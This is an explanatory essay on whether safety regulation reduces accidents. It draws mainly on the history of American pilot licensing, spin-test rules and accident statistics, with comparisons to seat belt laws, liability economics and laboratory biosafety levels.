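# Does safety law reduce accidents? Pilot certification and the regulation of risky research

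## The question, and how an accident rate can answer it

Safety regulation sets legal conditions on activities that can cause serious harm. It may require a licence beforehand, specific equipment, a limit on working hours, or a report afterwards. Governments apply it to flying, driving, factory work and laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and legislators are now debating how far to extend it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

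Much safety law binds people who already want to avoid accidents. Pilots are the clearest example, because a pilot who flies into a hillside usually dies, and no fine or suspended licence deters as strongly as that. What can a law add? The same question applies to any operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the risky activity, such as a pilot, an airline, a laboratory or an AI company. If wanting to be safe were enough, certification (official permission to act, given after tests of knowledge, skill, experience or health) would add expense without preventing accidents.

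### What the rules require

Pilots in the United States earn permission to fly in steps. With a student certificate, a learner can fly alone once an instructor approves, but can't carry passengers. A private certificate, which requires at least 40 hours of flying, allows the pilot to carry passengers but not to fly for hire. A commercial certificate, which normally requires 250 hours, allows the pilot to be paid. The highest level is the airline transport pilot certificate. Congress set a general minimum of 1,500 hours for it after a fatal airline crash near Buffalo in 2009, according to the magazine Reason.

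The rules for the flight itself also tighten from private flying to airlines. Plaza's *Accidents Shaped Aviation Safety and Regulations* compares three parts of the federal code. Part 91 covers private flights, corporate jets and training, and sets no rest periods for pilots. Part 135, for charter flights, adds more training and, for larger aircraft, a formal maintenance programme. Part 121, for airlines, requires two pilots with airline transport certificates, dispatchers who oversee each flight, and strict limits on duty hours. Safety improves in the same order. Airlines had 0.135 fatal accidents per million flights from 2018 to 2022, while flying outside the airlines produced 1,152 accidents in 2022 alone, 181 of them fatal. The rules alone may not explain the difference, because an airline also has better aircraft, longer runways and more experienced crews than a student practising landings.

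Unlike a pilot's certificate, which is issued to a person, a biosafety level applies to a laboratory room and the work done in it. There are four increasingly strict levels. At level 1, staff work on an open bench with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 2 is for microbes that cause disease but pose a moderate risk, such as salmonella. Access is restricted, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for work that could create droplets. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and air must flow inward to keep them from drifting out. Level 4 is for microbes such as the Ebola virus, which cause disease that is often fatal and hard to treat. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the microbes inside sealed cabinets.

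In a 2023 survey for Arb Research, Rose Hadshar found that most American biological safety standards are voluntary. The exception is the federal select agent programme, which makes it illegal to possess listed pathogens and toxins without registering. One expert told Hadshar that there is often no good evidence that a particular standard reduces risk.

### What a law might add

People who want to be safe can still misjudge how safe they are. The standard example in aviation is the pilot who flies by looking out of the window, under visual flight rules, and continues into cloud. Without the horizon, such pilots lose control or hit the ground. Stanton and Wilson, in *I'm good, just ask me*, describe a survey of 419 pilots in which those who rated their own skill above average outnumbered those who rated it below average by more than eight to one. Pilots who rated themselves higher were more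 likely to choose to continue into bad weather in an imagined flight.

That survey comes from an unpublished thesis, and pilots' answers to a questionnaire may not match how they fly. But a simulator study, *Visual Flight Rules Flight Into Instrument Meteorological Conditions*, had a similar result. Pilots' appraisal of their own skill was among the best predictors of whether they flew on or turned back, together with how well they judged visibility and how often they took risks. Wilson and Fallshore (2001), in *Optimistic and ability biases in pilots' decisions and perceptions of risk*, found the same overconfidence in 160 pilots, even though they had recruited 103 of them at safety seminars, where one would expect to find cautious pilots. In a compulsory test, an outside examiner judges a pilot's skill independently of the pilot's own opinion. The test also reaches pilots who would never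 attend a seminar, and the thesis research suggests that overconfident pilots are the least likely to attend.

In *The FAA's Impact on Small Businesses in the General Aviation Industry*, the economist Kenneth Button (2014) argued to a committee of Congress that a private market, perhaps with the help of insurers, would produce a sensible level of safety if pilots and aircraft owners were the only people at risk. The case for public rules rests on the external harm, which is the share of the loss that falls on everyone else, including other users of the airfield, rescuers and people on the ground.

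Suppose an operator can spend $20,000 a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If the operator stands to lose $10 million in an accident, the precaution saves it an average of 0.0005 × $10 million, or $5,000 a year, so even a careful operator would sensibly decline to buy it. If the accident would cost everyone together $100 million, the same precaution saves an average of $50,000 a year, two and a half times its price. The operator would need to have $40 million of its own at stake to break even on the purchase.

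Shavell (2008) sets out the general model in *Liability for Accidents*. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident does. Society does best when the sum of spending on care and expected harm, x + p(x)h, is as small as possible. An operator who bears only part of h counts only that part when choosing x, and so spends too little on care.

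Even without safety rules, the law could make the operator face the whole of h by letting victims sue. This fails when the operator cannot pay. With $10 million in assets, our operator can lose no more than $10 million in court, so the precaution is still worth only $5,000 a year to it. Lawyers call such an operator judgment-proof. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, added that injurers may escape suit altogether. An infection that nobody can trace to its source would be an example. A regulator, however, may know less about the risk than the operator does. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone.

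This argument is fairly weak for private flying. Button told the committee that the vast majority of people in accidents in general aviation, which is civil flying other than airline and charter service, were not third parties. The argument is stronger for airlines, whose passengers cannot judge the crew or the maintenance, and strongest where an accident can spread, as an infection can.

Competition can also push operators below the safety standard they would otherwise choose. In *Harsh Truth*, William Voss (2012), then head of the Flight Safety Foundation, worried that an American airline that adopts every voluntary safety programme may have to compete with a carrier that cuts costs and adopts none. A rule that binds both airlines removes the second carrier's cost advantage.

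Inside a company, managers put pressure on pilots to fly. According to the Anchorage Daily News (2014), Alaskan air taxi firms commonly pay pilots only for time in the air, which gives them a reason to take off in poor weather. Pilots on a salary may feel they have to justify it by flying. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes, has traced the pressure on these pilots to passengers, postal delivery policies, the pilots themselves and management. AVweb's *NTSB Cites Company Culture In Fatal Crash* reports that after a sightseeing aircraft hit an Alaskan mountain in 2015, killing nine people, the board concluded that the company's culture had put competition and revenue ahead of passenger safety.

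The evidence on how airlines' finances affect safety is mixed. Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with more accidents, particularly at smaller carriers. But BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later analysis of 133 airlines, in which the safest were those doing much better or much worse financially than usual. The later analysis suggests that the risk is highest when a financial target is just within reach.

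Deaths also did not rise after 1978, when Congress freed airlines to compete on fares and routes. Passenger deaths averaged 121.9 a year after the change, compared with 168.2 before it, according to the Cato Institute's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*. But federal safety rules stayed in force throughout, so the episode tests competition among airlines that still had to meet a legal minimum. That minimum also has to be enforced. In *Bering Air Crash Attributed to Excess Aircraft Weight and Improper Airspeed Management*, the NTSB reports that another Alaskan carrier routinely flew overweight and under-reported weights on company paperwork. It also found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, had not increased its oversight as the airline grew.

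People learn poorly from experience when accidents are rare. If a fatal accident happens once in 100,000 flight hours, a pilot who flies 100 hours a year would fly for a thousand years, on average, before having one. Pilots do have occasional near misses, events that could have become accidents but did not, and people tend to draw the wrong lesson from them. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports an experiment in which 142 pilots read about flights that took off into the same doubtful weather but ended differently. They judged a pilot who strayed into cloud and escaped much as they judged one whose flight was uneventful, and they judged the one who crashed more harshly, although all three had made the same decision to take off. Most of the participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience, so airline crews might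 do better. A law can pool the experience of thousands of operators and turn it into required training. A trade association could do the same if its members were willing to share their mistakes.

The last possibility is that most operators need no help and a few careless entrants cause much of the harm. If one operator in twenty is ten times as dangerous as the rest, that group causes about a third of all accidents, and a licence could do a lot of good just by keeping them out. I would not put much weight on this for aviation, partly because the evidence is of the wrong kind.

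Accidents cluster by type of flying. According to Button, amateur-built aircraft account for 22% of general aviation accidents but only 5% of flight hours, while corporate flying accounts for about 1% of fatal accidents and 14% of the hours. These figures don't show which pilots are careless. Licensing would also have to identify careless pilots and keep them from flying. AVweb's *Who Needs A Certificate Anyway?* concerns a pilot who had flown for decades without a licence.

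### How a rule can fail

A rule may require what people already do. From 1998 federal law required airbags on both sides of the front seat in new American cars and light trucks. Maheshri and Winston (2026) report in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that manufacturers were by then already steadily adding them to the models whose buyers would pay for them. The mandate may therefore deserve little of the credit for any lives airbags save. Seat belt use, by contrast, rose as states passed laws requiring it, from only 19% of Americans in 1985, around the time of the first state law, to about 68% by 1995, when 49 states had one.

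A rule may also encourage riskier behaviour. In the 1960s the federal government required new cars to have safety features such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns (listed in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules, compared that with the number who did die, and found no reduction in deaths. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman 1975) suggested that the rules had made crashes less dangerous to drivers, who responded by taking more risks, so that crashes became more frequent but less harmful. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect. It is most troubling when the extra risk falls on people the safety features don't protect, such as pedestrians.

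Critics disputed the size of the effect. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited studies in which belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it. By contrast, *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) noted that most earlier tests had found some offsetting, and its own results suggested that riskier driving had cancelled the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes.

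Seat belt laws offer a cleaner test, because states passed them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced deaths, with no significant support for risk compensation. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. If belted drivers had become more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen. They did not rise in the main results, though a few alternative versions of the analysis showed an increase.

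In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called the 1975 work primitive and said an undergraduate who handed it in today would have to redo it, but maintained that critics dispute the size of the response, not the basic theory. That seems about right. Some compensation is likely, and how much of the benefit it offsets varies from rule to rule.

In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old, which left owners and pilots to bear more of the cost of a crash. The economist Alex Tabarrok estimates that the chance of an accident then fell by about 13.6% (*The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes*, Mother Jones, 2013). Most of the drop seems to have come from people flying a little less and changing the kind of flying they did.

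Finally, a rule can push people toward a more dangerous alternative. American airlines let an adult hold a child under two instead of buying the child a seat. The pilots' association AOPA defends this by arguing that a family that can't afford the extra ticket might drive instead, at greater risk to the child. If a separate seat were compulsory, airline safety statistics might improve while more children died on the roads.

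### Reading the record

The number of accidents falls when people fly less, even if no one flies more safely. Researchers therefore divide the number of accidents by exposure, the amount of risky activity, measured in units such as flight hours or laboratory-years. This gives the accident rate. For example, 40 accidents in 800,000 flight hours is a rate of 5 per 100,000 hours.

An accident rate is only as reliable as its figure for hours flown. In general aviation, this figure comes from pilots' own reports, and Button called the data poor. The overall rate also depends on the mix of flying. Between 2008 and 2010, recession cut personal flying by about 4% and corporate flying, which is much safer, by 15%. That shift could raise the overall rate even if no pilot flew any worse.

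The simplest way to judge a rule, comparing the accident rate before and after it, can mislead because rates were often falling anyway. Maheshri and Winston estimate that America's road death rate fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010. At that pace, deaths per mile would fall by 26% in the ten years after a rule that had no effect.

Researchers can instead compare groups under different rules at the same time, but the groups may have differed before the rules took effect. This problem is called selection, and the earlier difference can be mistaken for the rule's effect. Such differences can be large. In 1980 the NTSB reported that air taxis in Alaska had nearly five times the nonfatal accident rate and more than twice the fatal accident rate of air taxis in the rest of the country, although federal air taxi rules covered both. The board blamed poor airfields, patchy weather information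 and a casual attitude to risk that it called the "bush syndrome".

Selection also distorts estimates of how much seat belts reduce deaths. Maheshri and Winston found that crash tests and police crash reports suggest wearing a belt cuts deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole populations suggest roughly 10%. They argue that careful drivers are more likely to buckle up, and that police reports leave out every crash that careful driving prevented. Part of the gap may also arise because a seat belt law can save only the people who buckle up because of it, so its effect on all deaths must be smaller than a belt's effect on one wearer.

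A stronger design combines the two comparisons. Anderson and colleagues accounted for each state's usual death rate and for nationwide changes each year, then attributed the remaining difference to the law. Before the stricter belt laws took effect, trends in the states that adopted them did not differ from those elsewhere. Deaths among vehicle occupants dropped by about 5% in the year of adoption, and the reduction was close to 9% after four or more years. Something else could still have changed in those states at the same time. Random assignment addresses this problem because only chance determines which group comes under the rule. Legislators rarely allow it, though California's workplace inspectors have chosen some of the workplaces they inspect at random.

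No study design can make up for a shortage of accidents. Suppose a region where four crashes are expected each decade introduces a rule that has no effect. If crashes occur independently and at a steady underlying rate, the chance of exactly k crashes when λ are expected is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, the Poisson formula. With λ = 4, the chances of zero, one and two crashes are 1.8%, 7.3% and 14.7%, so the rule has about a 24% chance of appearing to cut crashes by at least half. If a rule really did cut the expected number to two, there would still be a 14% chance of four or more crashes and no visible improvement. Such misleading results are much less likely with larger numbers. If forty crashes were expected, chance alone would produce twenty or fewer less than one time in 2,000.

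The safest industries are therefore the hardest to learn from. When Voss wrote in 2012, no major American airline had had an accident for more than a decade. Regulators had to justify a new safety rule largely by the deaths it would prevent, valued at about $6.4 million each, and there were hardly any deaths to count. Some disasters, such as a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, are so rare that nobody would expect one in the period even without the rule, so a clean record is little evidence that the rule works.

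## The first federal pilot licences in the United States

Until 1927 an American needed no federal permission to fly an aircraft or to sell rides in one. After the First World War the army had more training aircraft than it could use. Young pilots bought them for a few hundred dollars, flew from town to town performing stunts, and charged spectators for short flights. Charles Lindbergh was one of these barnstormers and paid for some of his flying lessons this way, according to The Henry Ford museum.

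The accident figures that made barnstormers notorious came from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, the manufacturers' trade association, which stood to gain from them because its members had to compete with cheap surplus aircraft. Time's *Aeronautics Dangerous Gypsies* reports the chamber's count for 1922, when about 1,200 civilian aircraft were flying. Half belonged to established companies with repair shops, regular inspections and experienced pilots, and these aircraft had 12 accidents that injured seven people. The chamber attributed 122 accidents and 100 injuries to "gypsy" pilots, its name for the barnstormers.

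Barnstormers had ten times as many accidents as the companies with about the same number of aircraft, but this compares accidents per aircraft, not per hour or per flight. The hourly rates would be equal only if barnstormers flew each aircraft ten times as many hours, which seems unlikely. The gap per flight could be much smaller, because rides were short and each one added a take-off and a landing. According to a figure attributed to the chamber's yearbook, such fliers caused 66% of fatal accidents in 1924, but they may also have done most of the flying.

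Flying without a federal licence could also be fairly safe. The Post Office's own air mail service flew 2.52 million miles in 1925, a third of them at night, with one fatal accident, according to *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*. One accident is too few to establish a rate, since a service averaging one fatal accident per million miles would still have had about a 28% chance of one or none over that distance. Even so, the record suggests that a careful employer could prevent some of the accidents that licensing was meant to prevent.

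President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926 at the urging of industry leaders, who believed that aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal action, according to the FAA. They had reason to care about other operators' crashes, because a barnstormer's accident probably frightened customers away from the airlines too. Support was not unanimous, and Aviation Week (1925), then called Aviation, warned manufacturers and operators about strict regulation. But the industry knew its new regulator, William MacCracken, who helped draft the Act and then ran the Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch. He had been general counsel of an air mail contractor, according to the FAA's *The First U.S. Federal Pilot License*.

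### What the Act required, and of whom

In the *Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Congress directed the Secretary of Commerce to foster civil aviation as well as regulate it. Anyone using an aircraft in interstate or foreign air commerce had to register it. Registered aircraft needed certificates, as did their pilots and mechanics. A violation carried a civil penalty of $500.

Whether a pilot needed a licence therefore depended on what counted as interstate air commerce. The Act covered carrying people or goods for hire, flying in the course of a business, and moving an aircraft to another place to do business there. Within the states, the flight also had to cross a state line, if only by passing through a neighbour's airspace. A barnstormer who flew from Ohio to a show in Indiana needed a licence, but one who spent the whole summer selling rides in Ohio in an unregistered aircraft did not. The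 museum curator Parks (2011) notes in *The first regulations* that aircraft flown only for pleasure needed no licence even on trips between states. The Act thus left out much of the flying that the chamber had complained about, although its traffic rules applied to every aircraft.

The first regulations, issued on 31 December 1926, required little of a private pilot by later standards. An applicant needed ten hours of solo flying, two of them in the previous 60 days. In the flight test, the applicant flew five gentle and three steep figure-of-eight turns, spiralled down from 2,000 feet with the engine throttled back, and touched down within 200 feet of a line chosen by the examiner. Doctors across the country gave applicants medical examinations on the government's behalf, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*.

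Aircraft had to pass tests too. Parks describes a half-hour flight at full load to check stability, followed by five figure eights around two markers without gaining or losing more than 200 feet of altitude. Once an aircraft was in service, the owner had to inspect it in detail after every 100 hours, and federal inspectors could examine it at any time.

Pilots who were already flying could continue while they waited for a decision, provided they applied by 1 May 1927. At the end of that year, 1,572 pilots had licences and another 2,573 had applied for them, according to *Rules of the road* (Parks, 2015). The early licence holders were not typical pilots. MacCracken, who had been a wartime flying instructor, took licence number one after Orville Wright declined both the licence and an offer to waive the examination. Pilots like these would probably have had fewer accidents than the average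 barnstormer with or without a licence. Because of this selection, a lower accident rate among licence holders would not by itself show that licensing prevented accidents.

A state could close the gap in the federal law by requiring a licence for flights within its borders. By the end of 1928, the American Bar Association and the Commerce Department had each drafted model laws for states to copy. States that adopted the federal licence early could be compared with those that waited, much as economists later compared states that passed seat belt laws at different times. The comparison would require accident counts and miles flown for each state, but the main federal tables of the period give national figures.

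### Accidents after 1927

The licensing system also produced the statistics needed to judge it. The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to record the causes of accidents, and the regulations required owners of licensed aircraft to report their miles every quarter. The earlier counts are much poorer, which makes a before-and-after comparison very difficult. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America's *Aircraft Year Book 1929* (1929) notes that 1928 was the first year in which official reports covered every accident, down to a broken wheel, so a rise in the count that year would be weak evidence that flying had become more dangerous.

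The United States had 1,062 flying accidents in 1928, which killed 368 people. Scheduled airlines had 85 of the accidents and 22 of the deaths, while student instruction had 134 accidents and 47 deaths. Most of the rest were classed as "miscellaneous" flying, which killed 105 pilots and 175 passengers. By contrast, only pilots and other aviation professionals were at risk in the more spectacular episodes of Lindbergh's memoir, according to a note in the Standard Ebooks edition.

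The yearbook gives the distance flown by the scheduled airlines, about 10.5 million miles, so we can calculate their accident rate. For later years, *U.S. Air Line Accidents* (1933) covers the airlines in the first half of 1932, and *Time* reports the government's airline figures for 1933 and 1934. The Civil Aeronautics Authority's *Civil Aeronautics Journal* (1940) covers "private flying", its term for all civil flying except scheduled transport. In the table, higher numbers mean safer flying.

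| Period | Airlines: miles per accident | Private flying: miles per accident | Private flying: miles per fatal accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 123,200 | – | – |
| January–June 1932 | 368,185 | 39,814 | 354,976 |
| 1933 | just over 500,000 | 44,431 | 391,334 |
| 1934 | nearly 700,000 | 50,267 | 406,463 |
| 1938 | – | 68,735 | 752,088 |
| 1939 (estimate) | – | 80,889 | 957,895 |

Airlines flew more than five times as far per accident in 1934 as in 1928. Their pilots already needed a federal licence in 1928, so its introduction cannot explain the later gain, though stricter standards might explain part of it. Some of the gain may also come from faster aircraft, which cover more miles in an hour and so raise the miles flown per accident even if the risk in each hour stays the same. Fatal accidents did not follow the trend from 1933 to 1934, rising from nine to ten while airlines flew roughly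 the same distance.

Much besides licensing was changing. The Aeronautics Branch switched on its first airway beacon in December 1926, a few weeks before it issued the first regulations. By January 1929 lights marked the whole transcontinental mail route, and by June radio beacons gave pilots a continuous course from Omaha to New York. The Act also required the Weather Bureau to provide forecasts for pilots.

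These aids probably mattered a lot to the airlines. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America blamed most of the airline deaths of 1928 on a lack of navigation equipment, in the aircraft and on the ground, which forced pilots to land in bad weather. A stricter flying test would not have helped them see in fog. The chamber also warned that a poorly trained pilot might pass the examination and still make the wrong decision in an emergency.

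The chamber had a commercial interest in equipment, since its members sold it. It still attributed 49% of the accidents to pilots' poor technique, bad judgment, disobedience or recklessness, and it thought better flying schools were the remedy. The Aeronautics Branch began requiring federal licences for flying schools in 1929, so anyone who simply compared years would credit the pilot's licence with any effect of this change as well.

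### Licensed and unlicensed flying

Comparing licensed and unlicensed pilots in the same year avoids some of these difficulties. Of the 1,062 pilots in the 1928 accident count, 556 had licences, 157 were flying on letters of authority, and 349, about a third, had neither. Whether that share is high depends on how much of the flying those pilots did.

Better figures exist for the first half of 1939, by which time officials called licences certificates, but they break down the mileage by whether the aircraft had a certificate, not the pilot. Aircraft without certificates flew only 1.2% of the miles in private flying. The Civil Aeronautics Authority placed 13 of the 95 fatal accidents in its uncertificated class, but that class also included certificated aircraft flown by pilots without certificates, whose miles are not part of the 1.2%. It is therefore misleading to divide the accidents by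 the miles, which makes the class look about 13 times as deadly as the rest.

The same tables allow a fairer calculation for accidents of all kinds. The uncertificated class had 58 accidents involving 61 aircraft, but only 33 of those aircraft actually lacked a certificate. Uncertificated aircraft flew 858,840 miles in the half-year, so one was in an accident for every 26,000 miles. Among certificated aircraft, 1,008 were in accidents over 71.8 million miles, or one for every 71,000. The accident rate was 2.7 times as high for uncertificated aircraft. Counting all 61 aircraft as uncertificated would have made it more than five times as high.

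The remaining difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because at the certificated rate about 12 uncertificated aircraft would have been in accidents, and 33 were. Much of it could be due to selection, since an owner who did not bother with a certificate may have been careless in other ways and may have had a worse aircraft to begin with. The type of flying also differed. Pleasure flights made up about two-thirds of the accidents in the uncertificated class and half of those in the main certificated class. The mileage figures for uncertificated aircraft may also be less reliable, since the duty to report mileage originally fell on owners of licensed aircraft.

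The causes of the accidents give little sign that untested pilots were the main problem. Investigators blamed pilots for 60% of the accidents in the uncertificated class and 63% of those in the certificated class. If lack of testing explained the difference between the groups, one might expect pilots to be blamed for a larger share of accidents in the uncertificated class, where some had never passed a test. This is weak evidence, because a careless owner could cause more mechanical failures as well as more pilot errors.

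The tables also give an estimate of how much of the decade's improvement might have come from the decline of uncertificated flying. If uncertificated aircraft fly a share s of all miles and have k times the accident rate of certificated aircraft, the overall rate is 1 + (k − 1)s times the certificated rate. Between 1932 and 1939, s fell from 10.6% to 0.8%. With k at 2.7 throughout, the multiplier falls from 1.18 to 1.01, which would have cut the overall accident rate by about 14%, compared with an actual fall of half.

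So most of the fall in accidents probably happened within certificated flying. This may not be true of fatal accidents. If the inflated ratio of 13 were right for them, the same calculation would give a reduction of about 52%, against an actual fall of 61%. The true figure is probably below 52%, but the published tables don't give enough information to calculate it.

The law was not the only reason uncertificated flying declined. The Henry Ford attributes the end of barnstorming to aircraft wearing out, audiences growing harder to please, performers dying, and the arrival of airlines and better aircraft along with the regulations. I think the licence probably helped, mainly by getting unsound aircraft and some unfit pilots out of the air sooner. The accident figures are compatible with that, but also with the licence having had very little effect.

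### The 1938 Act and the retreat from strict rules

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved the regulation of flying from the Commerce Department to a new agency, the Civil Aeronautics Authority. In one early case, the agency tried to keep out a careless pilot before he had an accident. Bruce Dunbar, a 19-year-old student in Massachusetts, applied for a private certificate after losing his driving licence several times for speeding. The agency's examiner accepted that he was a more skilful pilot than average, but concluded that he disregarded the law in the air as he did on the road. Dunbar's only witness, who had flown with him five or six times, described his flying as very conservative. The agency confirmed its refusal to certify him in January 1940.

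Dunbar would have received a licence if the agency had tested only his flying. Judging an applicant's character might prevent more accidents than testing skill, if past behaviour predicts crashes well enough, but one refusal is not enough evidence to tell whether it does. The agency also had to catch people who flew without ever applying. On the day it turned Dunbar down, it referred two men to the Attorney General for flying without valid pilot certificates.

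By 1945 nobody could legally fly without a certificate or permit. The private certificate now required at least 10 hours of instruction and 30 hours of solo flying, according to the American Historical Association's *Will There Be a Plane in Every Garage?* (1945). Applicants also had to be at least 17, of good character, able to read and speak English, and free of any physical defect that would make flying unsafe. They took a flying test and a written examination on the traffic and operating rules.

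Regulators had already relaxed some of the rules, and the manufacturers wanted them to go further. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce had once publicised the barnstormers' accidents, but its interests had changed, since strict licensing now made it harder for its members to sell aircraft. Its Personal Aircraft Council argued that a pilot's certificate should be no harder to get than a driving licence, and should require only a reasonable standard of flying and a written test. The council also complained that airworthiness rules added far more to the price of a small aircraft than safety justified, and it wanted to leave more of the design to manufacturers.

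Officials replied that licensing mattered more for aircraft than for cars, because the public and its property needed protection. But of the 161 people killed in private flying accidents in the first half of 1939, the Civil Aeronautics Authority classed only two as third parties. Another 77 were passengers, so protecting passengers was the stronger argument for a licence. The American Historical Association told readers that regulators had adopted each rule only, "presumably, after careful study and proof" that it would make flying safer.

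## Spins and instrument flying in the private pilot's test

In 1949 American regulators removed the spin manoeuvre from the private pilot's flying test because they expected this to make flying safer. In 1960 they began requiring applicants to show that they could control the aircraft by its instruments alone. Applicants had to pass a flying test before and after both changes, so any effect the changes had on accidents must have come from what the test contained.

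### Stalls and spins

A wing produces lift as long as air flows smoothly over it. Tilting the wing more steeply into the oncoming air increases the lift, but only up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle the smooth flow breaks up and much of the lift disappears. This is called a stall, and it is unrelated to the engine stopping. It usually happens when an aircraft flies too slowly with its nose too high, though a steep turn or a sharp pull on the controls can cause one at higher speed. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose, and the aircraft typically loses 100 to 350 feet of height in the process, according to the AOPA Air Safety Institute's *Stall and Spin Accidents*.

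If the nose is swinging sideways as the aircraft stalls, one wing stalls more deeply than the other. The difference in lift keeps the aircraft rolling and turning, and it falls in a tight corkscrew called a spin. A small training aircraft loses about 500 feet in each three-second turn. To recover, the pilot closes the throttle, centres the ailerons (the panels on the wings that control roll), applies full rudder against the rotation and pushes the control column forward. Even a perfect recovery can take more than 1,000 feet of altitude.

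Smithsonian magazine's *The Spin Debate* describes a typical accident. A pilot turning towards the runway at 300 or 400 feet overshoots and uses extra rudder to bring the nose round. The aircraft banks too steeply, so the pilot turns the wheel the other way to level the wings. The lower wing drops further, and the aircraft spins into the ground.

### Why regulators dropped the spin

Under the old rules, an applicant for a private certificate had to recover from a spin of at least one turn in each direction. According to AOPA's *Teaching The Stall/Spin Safely*, students typically began spins in about their sixth hour of training and could practise them alone from about the thirteenth.

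The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Elimination of Spin Test Requirements* (1949) ended the spin test requirement for private pilots from 15 August. The board, which by then wrote the federal flying rules, instead required instruction in preventing and recovering from stalls. Only future flight instructors still had to show they could handle a spin.

The board gave two reasons for dropping the spin test. Accident statistics showed that the stall was the most dangerous manoeuvre, and an aircraft that does not stall cannot spin. The board also thought the change would encourage manufacturers to build spin-resistant aircraft and schools to use them. On the day the rule took effect, the Civil Aeronautics Administration's *Primary and Commercial Pilot Training Curriculum Requirements for Approved Airman Agencies* (1949) urged, but did not require, flying schools to spend the time saved on more stall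 practice.

Neither document mentions the reason people often give today, that students were dying in spin practice. About half a century later, John Wensel, an FAA manager, told Smithsonian magazine that 48% of fatal accidents in that era had involved a stall or spin, and that most of those were related to training. According to AOPA's *To spin or not to spin*, practice spins killed more pilots at the time than accidental ones. Neither account gives a count, and the training accidents Wensel described may include stalls that happened outside spin practice.

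The claim is still plausible, because a compulsory exercise exposes every student to its risk, including the many who would never have faced it otherwise. There were many students, as the number of private pilots rose from 20,832 just before the war to 328,380 by 1949, according to AOPA's *The spin training debate rages on 65 years later*. Flying schools also had a commercial reason to welcome the change, because the post-war training boom was fading by 1948 and they could no longer afford to lose students who were afraid of spins.

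### Stall accidents before and after

The usual evidence for the 1949 decision is the fall in the share of fatal accidents involving a stall or spin. AOPA puts that share at 48% in 1945–48, 22% in 1967–69 and 12% in 1972–79.

Rich Stowell, an instructor who has flown more than 23,000 spins, told AOPA that these numbers do not show that removing spin training reduced accidents. In the 1940s, he said, "stall/spin" was almost a generic term for an accident. The NTSB did not consistently separate stalls, spins, spirals and "mushes" (in which a stalled aircraft sinks without spinning) until 1965, and it changed its coding in 1982. A figure for "stall/spin" accidents might therefore include spins alone or all four types.

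The shares depend heavily on the definition. When all four types are counted, the shares in the NTSB's accident database are much higher than AOPA's and hardly change over time.

| Period | Share of fatal accidents | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–48 | 48% | "Stall/spin", loosely defined |
| 1967–69 | 22% | "Stall/spin" |
| 1972–79 | 12% | Stall/spin as a primary factor |
| 1962–81 | 28% | Stalls, spins, spirals and mushes |
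| 1982–2007 | 24% | Stalls, spins, spirals and mushes |
| 2000–2014 | almost 24% | All stalls, non-commercial flights only |

The last figure comes from the AOPA Air Safety Institute, which analysed 2,015 stall accidents. The apparent fall to 12% in the 1970s is therefore probably due largely to a narrower definition. The fall from 48% to 28% could be real, unless officials in the 1940s also counted crashes that nobody would now call a stall.

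The share of fatal accidents that involve a stall also depends on how many accidents have other causes, so it helps to convert the share into a rate. Air Facts' *Carnage in the beginning…* gives about 4.8 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours of private flying in 1952 and about 2 in the late 1970s. If 48% of the 1952 accidents involved a stall, the rate of fatal stall accidents was 2.3 per 100,000 hours. With a 28% share, the late-1970s rate was 0.56. Fatal stall accidents therefore fell by about three-quarters, while other fatal accidents fell by about 42%. But if the true share in 1952 was also about 28%, stall accidents declined no faster than the rest. Either way, there is no sign that stall accidents became more common after pilots stopped having to learn spins.

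Other changes could have produced much of the decline. The late 1940s were an unusual starting point because hundreds of thousands of new pilots were flying. In 1951 the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Knowledge, Experience, and Skill Requirements for Private Pilot Rating* introduced a fuller written examination and more training in cross-country flying. It followed a study of private pilots' accidents, 76% of which involved pilots with roughly 50 to 300 hours' experience. The decline also continued long after 1949. Stall and spin accidents fell 43%, from 1,261 in 1967–69 to 723 in 1974–76, according to AOPA's *Stall/Spin*, although the private pilot's test did not include spins in those years.

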